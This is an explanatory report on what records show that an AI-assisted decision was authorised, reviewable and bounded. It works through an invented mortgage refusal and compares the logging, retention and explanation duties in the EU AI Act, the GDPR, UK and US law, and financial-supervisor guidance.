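# Proof of control over AI decisions, and why the authorization record is often incomplete

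## What it means to prove that an AI decision was under control

Organisations use AI systems to score loan applicants, read insurance claims and draft medical notes, and some now let software send payments and emails without a person typing the command. Many of these systems are predictive models, which produce a number or a label. Others are AI agents, which produce text or scores and also carry out actions through software tools. With either kind, an outsider such as a regulator, an insurer, a court or a company that buys or funds loans may later want proof that the organisation had a particular decision under control.

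Proving that an AI decision was under control requires an authorization trail: linked records showing who gave authority for the decision, what that person approved, within what limits, and what people and systems then did. At least two organisations usually hold parts of this trail: the provider, which supplies the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how, when something goes wrong, the organisation often cannot reconstruct which version was running, who approved its release or why somebody changed it. The information is in configuration files, engineering tools and email threads, or nobody captured it.

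### Authorised, reviewable, bounded

"Under control" covers three separate claims, and an outsider can accept one while rejecting another. A decision was authorised if someone with the power to allow it did so. It was reviewable if a person could examine and change it. It was bounded if it stayed within the system's operating limits, meaning the uses, amounts, data and actions the organisation had approved for it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) set a similar test for agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources: every consequential action should be traceable to a person, bounded by what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions from end to end.

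To support a claim that an action was authorized, a firm needs a record of permission that predates the action and states what the permission covers. An approval is a recorded act by which a person accepts a proposed decision or action. A grant is a permission that a system other than the agent issues and records, stating what the agent may do and for whom. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice. If the approval appears only as a line in the agent's own log reading "user confirmed", it is weak evidence, because the agent wrote it. A grant that a separate authorization server issued before the transfer, naming the supplier and the amount, is much stronger evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) relies on this difference between a logged confirmation and a grant, and adds that neither shows what the person understood.

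Authority often passes from a person to a system and from one system to another, in a sequence called the delegation chain. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists what a reviewer should be able to reconstruct from this chain: who started the work and what authority they held at that moment, which agent delegated to which, which agent opened which data and under what permission, and which agent combined the results into the final output. A log of individual software calls is not enough, because it doesn't connect the last call to the person who started the work.

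Authority is also easy to confuse with accountability. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) defines authority as permission to commit the organisation and accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it. A department head may have to answer for a refusal that a system issued without anyone's approval. Naming the person accountable for a decision therefore does not prove that anyone authorised it.

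The claim that a decision was reviewable depends on human review, meaning that a person examines an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to reject it. The firm has to show that this power was real. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes systems in which people can override an output from systems in which certain actions cannot go ahead until a person has judged them. The two designs leave different evidence, because when people can override an output but don't have to judge it, an unchanged output looks the same whether the reviewer agreed with it or never opened it.

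The firm also has to show what the reviewer had in front of them. *ANASSA* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work with spatial data, gives a fairly complete list of fields for an approval record: the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence the approver viewed, and the exact revision of the plan being approved. A button that stores only a name and a time omits most of these. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where an assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up plans that clinicians may accept, edit or overwrite. To show that clinicians could and did correct the drafts, the hospital would want each draft alongside the note the clinician signed, and a count of how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged.

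To check the claim that a decision was bounded, an outsider compares the approved limits with what the system did when it made the decision. As Zhao puts it, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined bank that releases a mortgage-advice assistant to a subset of its customers. If a customer later complains, the bank has to show that this customer belonged to the approved group and that the approved version was answering. The record therefore needs to state the limits alongside the approval. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that readers stretch status words when the record omits their limits, so that "accepted" becomes "true" and "released" becomes "cleared for any use". Readers can easily make the same mistake when an AI system is described as "approved".

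### A refused mortgage

Suppose a lender declines a mortgage application. A vendor's model extracts the applicant's income from their documents. A scoring model uses that figure and other data to recommend refusal. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend, sees the recommendation and clicks "accept". A rules engine, software that applies fixed if-then instructions, then sends the refusal letter. The lender is the deployer, and the vendor is the provider of the extraction model.

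The case is invented, but its first step is ordinary practice. National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* describes one vendor's platform. The vendor says the platform links every figure that a language model extracts to its position on the borrower's original document, and keeps the model's original output beside the validated value that the user sees.

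Seven links connect the lender's rules to the refusal of the applicant. The last is the effect, which is the change an action makes in the world, such as a payment sent or a claim refused.

| Link | In the mortgage case |
|---|---|
| Policy | The lender's written rules on lending and on its use of AI |
| System approval | The decision to let the two models work on live applications, and on which kinds |
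| Model version and inputs | The versions of both models that ran that day, the applicant's documents, the extracted income |
| Output | The recommendation to refuse |
| Human acceptance | The underwriter's click on "accept" |
| Downstream action | The rules engine's dispatch of the letter |
| Effect | The applicant has a refusal and no loan |

The three claims depend on different links. Whether the refusal was authorised depends mostly on the policy, the system approval and the click. Whether it was bounded depends on comparing the system approval with the versions and inputs the lender used. Whether it was reviewable depends on what the underwriter could see and change before the letter went out.

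Much depends on the click here, but its meaning is unclear. The underwriter may have checked the income against the payslips, or may have accepted the score and assumed that somebody else had checked. Hill's theory concerns how the grounds for a decision can be lost before it is approved. For example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves it. Nobody has made an obvious error, yet the doubts and assumptions in the original may have been left out. Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, meaning that the approver lacks grounds that the decision needed. The theory is conceptual and Hill reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often approvals fail in this way.

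### Explanations, logs and policies

A lender can have plenty of documentation about this refusal, such as an explanation of the model's reasoning, a technical log or a written policy, and still have no trail. People easily mistake each of these for proof of control.

An explanation describes how the inputs led to the output, for example that the mortgage applicant's low income and existing debts lowered the score. Even a perfect explanation would not show whether anyone had approved the scoring model for this kind of applicant. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that explanations of models miss much of what outsiders need, because problems often come from the purpose an organisation uses the model for, mistaken assumptions about it, or the people and procedures around it. Drawing on English administrative law, the paper proposes keeping records at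 every stage, from commissioning a system to the consequences of its decisions, so that others can review the whole process.

Reasons that a language model writes about its own output are even weaker evidence. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) recommends keeping such text as a model-generated assertion, unless the method that produced it has passed its own tests of stability and provenance. The paper treats fixed reason codes from the controlling software separately. The timing of an explanation also matters. Brandes recounts that American courts reviewing government agencies look to the grounds the agency invoked when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies afterwards. That rule does not govern a private lender's refusal, but the same worry applies, since a reader cannot tell an accurate explanation written months later from a rationalisation.

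A good audit trail may still explain very little. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that an agent's provider can log a great deal and still be unable to tell which retrieval, tool call or model step determined a contested decision.

A technical log is the running record that software keeps of requests, errors and changes of state. In a small test, *Brain API* (2026) compared an ordinary admission log, which a checker writes as it admits or rejects one proposed action at a time, with the fuller decision record that the paper's own system produces. Of six questions that an auditor might ask, the log was enough to answer two: whether the checker admitted the request, and why it turned down a rejected alternative. The log did not show which capability served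 the request, what else the system considered or whether a compliant alternative existed, and an auditor could not re-derive the decision from it. The fuller record was enough to answer all six, but the same people designed the questions and the record, so the comparison favors their system. None of the six questions is about which person authorized the request, so even the fuller record may not be an authorization trail.

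One cause of this is what Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity", where the people who build and run a system do not think to record its organisational side, perhaps because they do not know that it will matter. They also warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can hide what a reviewer needs, so logging everything is no remedy. A technically secure log can have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries, without completeness, meaning that every relevant event was recorded. To check completeness, an auditor uses an independent record of the same events, written by a system or party that the audited one does not control. For the refusal letter, this could be an outside mailing company's dispatch list.

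A written policy states what should happen, so to use it as evidence about one refusal, the lender has to show that a particular person or system applied a particular version of a rule to the facts of that case. Brandes argues that organisations usually keep the material that went into a decision and the outcome, but lose this link between them. He examined 25 real notices from 25 online platforms, which European law requires to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. In 18 of the notices, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform cited. The sample is small, and a language model coded the notices, though Brandes checked its coding. Even so, the law prescribes what these notices must contain, while a private lender's internal file may follow no such template.

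### Who asks, and what they can do about a poor answer

Cobbe and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that an account is always owed to a particular forum, which can question the person giving it and impose consequences. The forums that ask about AI decisions differ considerably in the consequences they can impose.

Regulators can examine a firm's files and fine it, but what they can demand depends on which duties are in force. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that people in the European Union already have a right to an explanation of certain AI-based decisions that affect them, including credit decisions. But the authorities' power under the AI Act to demand the system's logs begins about sixteen months after that right does.

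Companies that buy or fund loans can turn them down. In the United States, many lenders sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac and use the proceeds to lend again, so the buyers' terms can bind a lender as tightly as a regulation. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025 16* (2025) introduced an AI governance framework, effective 3 March 2026. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), in its April text, required lenders to disclose promptly on request what types of AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* notes that the Fannie Mae letter does not distinguish between a lender's own tools and a vendor's. The letter would therefore cover the income-extraction model in the mortgage case.

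An insurer can decline to cover the lender's liability for AI decisions, or cover it only with exclusions. Before any loss has happened, the insurer asks how the lender runs its systems in general. If the lender later makes a claim, the insurer may ask about a specific decision.

If the refused applicant sues, a court may order the lender to disclose its records of that one application, perhaps years after the letter went out. By then the underwriter may have left and the vendor may have replaced its model, and the lender can hand over only what somebody kept at the time.

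## What statutes require organisations to record

Statutes partly determine which records a lender will still have when a refused applicant sues. Some require that a system be able to record events. Others require the organisation to keep particular records for a fixed time, to put a competent person in charge of review, or to give the applicant reasons. A lender can meet one of these requirements and still have no records that would meet another.

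### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the scoring model in the mortgage case does too. The model that reads income from the applicant's documents may not, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and the Act's recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The refusal could then rest on a figure from a model for which the Act requires no logs.

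The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the recitals, this was because technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

The amendment also moved the cut-off for older systems. If a high-risk system went on the market or into service before the new dates, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installs a scoring model in 2026 and doesn't change its design could use it into the 2030s without having to keep logs under the AI Act. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

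### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July amendment left the article's wording unchanged. The system must be able to log events relevant to three purposes: identifying when it presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. These are product-safety purposes, and none of them concerns whether somebody had the authority to refuse a particular applicant.

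Only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera, has a list of what its records must contain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires them to include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, although national law can waive this for police and border work.

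The Act is stricter again when police run a targeted search of recorded footage for a suspect. Article 26 requires them to ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review, for authorization beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a suspect. They must also document each use in the police file. These duties come close to requiring an authorization trail, whereas for a mortgage refusal the Act requires only the ability to log "relevant" events.

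Organisations largely decide for themselves what is relevant. Under a non-binding guide to Article 12 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), each organisation works out why it needs a record, what the record should achieve and which fields it should contain. For every measure that reduces a risk, the organisation then decides whether it needs evidence that the measure operated. AESIA suggests recording the user's identity, the model version and settings, the inputs and their source, and the outputs. In its example of a system for promoting employees, the log also includes the assessors' comments, the promotion decision and the justification for it. A lender that copied this example would have a good part of an authorization trail. But the fields are only suggestions, and a lender that logged just scores and error messages could also argue that it had met Article 12.

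Zhao notes that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Suppose the lender states that an underwriter reviewed every refusal in March. By Zhao's definition, an outsider can audit that statement only if the lender has fixed four things in advance: the policy and its version, the refusals and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the statement holds. A system can comply with Article 12 even if its log shows every run of the scoring model but nothing about the underwriters.

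Two forthcoming technical standards could fill some of this gap. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one written with the AI Act in view. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027 for the European standard, and its *Artificial intelligence* gives 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to build to the published texts.

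Even then, the standards may not resolve Zhao's question. The catalogue describes ISO/IEC 24970 as covering common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system. That should help organisations write comparable logs, but it doesn't guarantee that the logs will contain what a disappointed applicant needs. In September 2026, Zhao looked at draft guidance from several standards bodies, and none of the drafts available to read named the records needed for a particular claim.

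### Overseers, and six months of logs

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

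Outside remote biometric identification, neither article requires an overseer to look at each output or to record having done so. The lender could appoint a well-trained underwriter with full power to overrule the scoring model and comply with both. Its files would then contain proof of the appointment but perhaps no record of what the underwriter did with this application. For credit scoring, Article 27 requires one more document, which also records a plan. Before first use, the deployer must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, describe how human oversight will work, and notify the authority of the results.

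Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the deployer's duties, limits this duty to logs under the deployer's control, and Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. If the scoring model runs on the vendor's servers, the lender may control very little of the log and will want a contract that lets it obtain the rest. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean a longer period.

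Providers must keep an AI system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An applicant who sues three years after being scored may find a full description of the scoring model but no log from that day.

Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of that system, not just its deployer. A lender that set up an ordinary chatbot to rank mortgage applicants would take on the provider's duties under Articles 12, 14 and 19, even though it probably wouldn't think it had built an AI product.

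### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018, and the AI Act leaves it in place. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires whoever controls personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance with the law's principles, which include lawfulness, fairness and accuracy. It does not list the records that would demonstrate compliance.

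Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

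Many organisations took "solely" to mean that Article 22 did not apply if there was a human at the end of the process. The EU Court of Justice made that much harder to argue in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely a person is to repay and sends the score to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave general information, withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that the lender made the decision.

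The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

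For the mortgage lender, this means that whether the underwriter's click counts as a decision depends on evidence. If a low score nearly always ends in refusal, that suggests the score is the decision, even if the underwriter is formally responsible for it. To argue otherwise, the lender would need figures on how often underwriters departed from the recommendation, and preferably some files showing why. The judgment concerned a score that one company passes to another, so a lender that scores applicants with its own model could try to argue that it doesn't apply, but the question of whether the underwriter contributes anything would remain.

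In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check found her credit insufficient. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the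 person's interest in disclosure.

The judgment creates no duty to keep logs, but compliance is difficult without them. To describe the procedure it actually applied two years ago, rather than its current model in general terms, a company needs to know which model version ran and what data went into it.

Both rulings interpret the GDPR as adopted in 2016, which the European Commission has proposed changing. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the AI amendment as part of a November 2025 package that also contains changes to data processing law. The GDPR proposal, which would reword Article 22, is a separate bill. The regulation passed in July 2026 amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety and machinery regulations, not the GDPR. People often call both the "Digital Omnibus", but the passage of the AI regulation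 is not evidence that the GDPR bill has passed.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

If an underwriter really weighs each file, Article 22 does not apply to the lender's decision, and the applicant loses the rights that depend on it. Article 86 of the AI Act would still cover that applicant, because it applies to adverse decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person was also involved. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

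A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that this last condition will make Article 86 secondary to the GDPR's equivalent right. That seems correct for fully automated decisions, but less so for the many decisions in which a person takes part. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively. An account of "the role of the AI system" would also have to cover what the underwriter did, so a lender that never recorded this will struggle to give an honest account.

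The dates alone do not show whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated text, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* therefore treats the right as already existing. But a lender could argue that no system is high-risk until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The lender's better argument is that the Act exempts operators of older systems from everything except its outright prohibitions. If courts accept this argument, the right would have little effect on the scoring models that lenders use today.

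### British and American rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. An organisation that makes significant automated decisions about people must inform them of the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

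California's privacy agency has a more exact test for human involvement in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which impose duties from 1 January 2027. The rules cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An auditor could look for evidence of these in training records, a record of what was on the reviewer's screen, and a written delegation of authority. Covered businesses must give notice before using such a tool. They must also generally let people opt out and, on request, explain how the tool reached its output. Much of a mortgage file falls outside these rules because California's privacy statute exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

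American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before current AI systems existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to notify an applicant of a refusal, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The creditor must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the creditor actually considered, and there is no exception for a model too complicated to explain.

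Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the application, the information it used and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer. In a case like the invented one, if the extraction model misread a payslip, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would accurately explain why the system refused but be wrong about the applicant's income. Someone with both the payslip and the extracted figure could find the error. The file does not have to show whether anyone approved the refusal, or who did.

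Since October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years. This data includes the system's inputs, its outputs, and the data used to customise it for that employer. New York City's hiring law instead requires a yearly bias audit of the automated tool.

Colorado passed a wider statute, SB 24-205, in 2024. As passed, it requires a deployer that uses a high-risk system in an adverse decision on matters such as credit, housing or work to tell the person the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed. The deployer must also let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and debate over a rewrite continued. The 2024 text is good evidence of what lawmakers wanted deployers to be able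 to show, but a firm doing business in Colorado should check for later amendments before treating it as current law.

| Law | Capability | Record to keep | Reviewer | Reason owed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logging, override, stop | Logs, at least six months | Competent people assigned to oversee the system | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
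| GDPR | None specified | Whatever demonstrates compliance | Human intervention for certain solely automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| UK, 2025 Act | None specified | Whatever demonstrates compliance | Meaningful involvement, or intervention on request | Information about the decision |
| US Regulation B | None specified | Application, information used and reasons, 25 months | None | Specific principal reasons |
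| California privacy rules | None specified | No general decision log | A person who can interpret, analyse and change, if the firm claims human involvement | How the tool reached its output, on request |
| California employment rules | None specified | Automated-decision data, four years | None | None |
| Colorado, 2024 text | None specified | Impact assessments, three years | Human review on appeal, where feasible | Principal reasons and the AI's contribution |

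None of these laws requires an ordinary lender to keep a record linking a named person's approval to a specific refusal and to the limits in force at the time. A lender that wants such a record will have to design it, and its legal reasons for doing so will mostly be indirect, such as having to show that the underwriter's involvement was real.

### Keeping logs and deleting data

A useful log of a mortgage decision contains a lot of personal data, including the applicant's income, debts and perhaps health. The GDPR requires organisations to hold no more of this data than they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The AI Act does not override those principles, and its six-month minimum retention period for logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

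The GDPR itself provides the best argument for keeping detailed logs. Article 5(2) requires the organisation to prove that it treated people lawfully, and an applicant cannot contest a decision that nobody can reconstruct. The right to erasure also has exceptions for data needed to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. On this view, deleting the inputs after six months mainly protects the lender.

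Data protection lawyers reasonably reply that keeping records because a court case may require them would justify keeping everything about everyone, which the storage rules exist to prevent. A full log also duplicates the loan file, often with weaker access controls and more engineers able to read it, and every extra month of storage prolongs its exposure to a breach. AESIA takes a middle position in its guide, which says organisations should define the scope of each record to avoid collecting irrelevant information, keep it for an appropriate period and then delete it securely.

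Data minimisation is a weak reason for omitting the entries an authorization trail most needs: the model version, the approved limits, the time of the approval, the version of the lending policy and the underwriter's name. The first four contain almost nothing about the applicant. The underwriter's name is personal data, but an employer can usually justify keeping a record of who exercised its authority. The AI Act's rule for police searches makes a similar distinction. If the judge or authority refuses authorisation, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search, but they must still document each use in the police file.

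The inputs are harder to record. A lender can delete an applicant's payslip and keep a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. If the applicant later produces the same file, the lender can use the hash to confirm that its model read that payslip. If neither side still has the file, nobody can recover the income figure from the hash or check whether the model misread it.

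## What financial supervisors and lenders ask to see

Financial supervisors can ask for records that general statutes leave out. Some want evidence of a governance programme, meaning the policies, tests, approvals and reviews a firm uses to manage all its AI. Others want the record of a single decision. In securities trading, EU supervisors receive much of that record every working day. In lending and insurance, supervisors and loan buyers mostly ask about the programme.

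### Trading firms already report who or what decided

An investment firm that buys or sells a listed share in the EU must report the trade to its national supervisor by the end of the next working day. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 sets out the report's 65 fields. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm inside the firm responsible for the decision to trade, if the firm was trading for itself or had discretion over a client's money. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, such as choosing the trading venue. The firm must give each algorithm an identification code unique to one set of software code or one trading strategy, and may never reuse it for another.

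A companion regulation, 2017/589, covers the approval of the algorithm itself. A person designated by senior management must authorise its deployment and any substantial update. For each material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. If an algorithm sells a large block of shares at 10:04 and the price drops, the supervisor can find the code identifying the algorithm in the transaction report, then ask the firm who approved the version running that morning.

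The supervisor can also check the firm's account against other records. The trading venue keeps its own record of orders, and an investment firm on the other side of the trade files its own report. High-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, so the supervisor can put events from different firms in order.

A lender or an insurer would find most of this harder to produce.

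| | A share trade | A mortgage or an insurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One order, filled at a definite moment | A judgement that builds up over days or weeks |
| Terms | Instrument, price, quantity, time | Documents, estimates, policy wording, discretion |
| Outside record | The venue's order data, often the other firm's report | The customer's own documents and the decision letter |
| Who decided | One code for a person or an algorithm | Often several people and systems, with no common code |

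Even in trading, the fields simplify what happened. If a trader and an algorithm both shape the execution, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. Under the same rule, a lender would have to state in writing whether its underwriters or its scoring model refuse applicants, which many lenders would probably prefer to leave vague. The report also doesn't state why the algorithm sold or whether it stayed within its limits. There is no transaction report at all when an algorithm decides not to buy, which is the trading equivalent of refusing a mortgage.

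American mortgage reporting suggests that standard fields can cover refusals too. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act rules that took effect in 2018, larger lenders report applications they refuse as well as loans they make. They give the reasons for denial, the name and version of the model behind the credit score they relied on, and the result from certain automated underwriting systems. But the rules cover only systems that a securitiser, government insurer or guarantor developed, so a lender may not have to report the result from a model it built itself. Lenders also identify the loan officer who handled the application, who is usually not the underwriter who refused it.

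### American bank guidance after April 2026

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, which became the main American guidance on bank models. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one well enough for a newcomer to understand it, and have people independent of the developers validate it. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

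The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, excluding simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies regard them as "novel and rapidly evolving".

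If the lender in the mortgage case were a large bank, this guidance would cover its scoring model, which is a model in the agencies' sense. It would not cover the rules engine that sends the letter, because that software follows fixed rules. It would also not cover the tool that reads income from the applicant's documents if that tool runs on a generative language model.

For the scoring model, the bank would still want to show an examiner development test results, a validation of the model's reasoning, comparisons of its predictions with what borrowers later did, monitoring results, and policies that assign responsibility. The guidance also discusses how to validate a model supplied by a vendor. None of this evidence shows what the underwriter did with a particular applicant's file.

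The guidance also gives examiners little leverage. According to the OCC, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law, but a missing validation report alone is not grounds for criticism.

No specific model guidance has replaced SR 11-7 for the excluded systems. Banks that use them must still meet general safety and soundness standards, including adequate internal controls, and Regulation B still requires reasons for a refusal, whatever software produced it. Neither requirement specifies what evidence would show that an AI agent acted within its authority. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that this leaves bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves.

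The exclusion is defensible because validation methods that compare predicted defaults with actual ones are hard to apply to an agent that carries out a twenty-step task, and detailed rules written in early 2026 might have been out of date within a year. But careful banks will probably stretch their existing model controls to cover agents while others keep very little, and examiners have no agreed list to compare them with. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". That request would collect comments without imposing duties, so banks would still have to wait for any guidance that followed.

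### What the Financial Stability Board would have firms document

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Its consultation report of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), went into the detail that the American agencies avoided. It offered banks, insurers and other institutions a "menu" of 12 practices and included generative and agentic AI from the start.

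Its section on documentation centres on an inventory of AI uses. For each use, the firm would record the underlying model and why it was chosen, approved and prohibited uses, data sources, known limitations, the people responsible, dependence on other systems or vendors, and the findings of tests and monitoring. The FSB found that some large international banks keep all this in dedicated software that also tracks approvals, while some banks that use less AI keep it in spreadsheets.

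Such an inventory would be good evidence of operating limits. It might show, for instance, that a lender had approved its scoring model for salaried applicants and prohibited its use for the self-employed. Only the loan file could show which kind of applicant the model scored in a given case.

The proposals for AI agents come much closer to an authorization trail. Some banks already record which tools each agent can use and what guardrails apply to it. In more mature organisations, this has become a form of certification, where the bank reviews an agent, approves it within defined boundaries and records its permitted scope in the inventory. The FSB also suggests giving agents individual identifiers, much as trading firms give codes to algorithms. Where an agent handles money, a bank might require human approval or two separate authorisations above a certain value, deny the agent direct access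 to payment systems, and keep an audit trail of its transactions.

The bank might also log the data and tools the agent used, its reasoning at each decision point, and the final outcome, including whether the agent judged that it had succeeded. A reviewer can use the tool calls to check whether the agent stayed within its limits, for example by seeing whether it opened more customer records than its task needed. The reasoning text is weaker evidence, like other explanations a model writes about its own output.

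In its section on explainability, the FSB distinguishes explaining how a model behaves overall from explaining a single output. For a credit scoring model, explaining a single output would mean giving the main factors behind one borrower's score. For an agent, it would mean tracing the steps and tool calls that led to the result, so the explanation and the log would be largely the same. The FSB warns that methods for explaining an output after the fact have their own limits, and some rely on further models. It advises firms to combine methods rather than rely on one.

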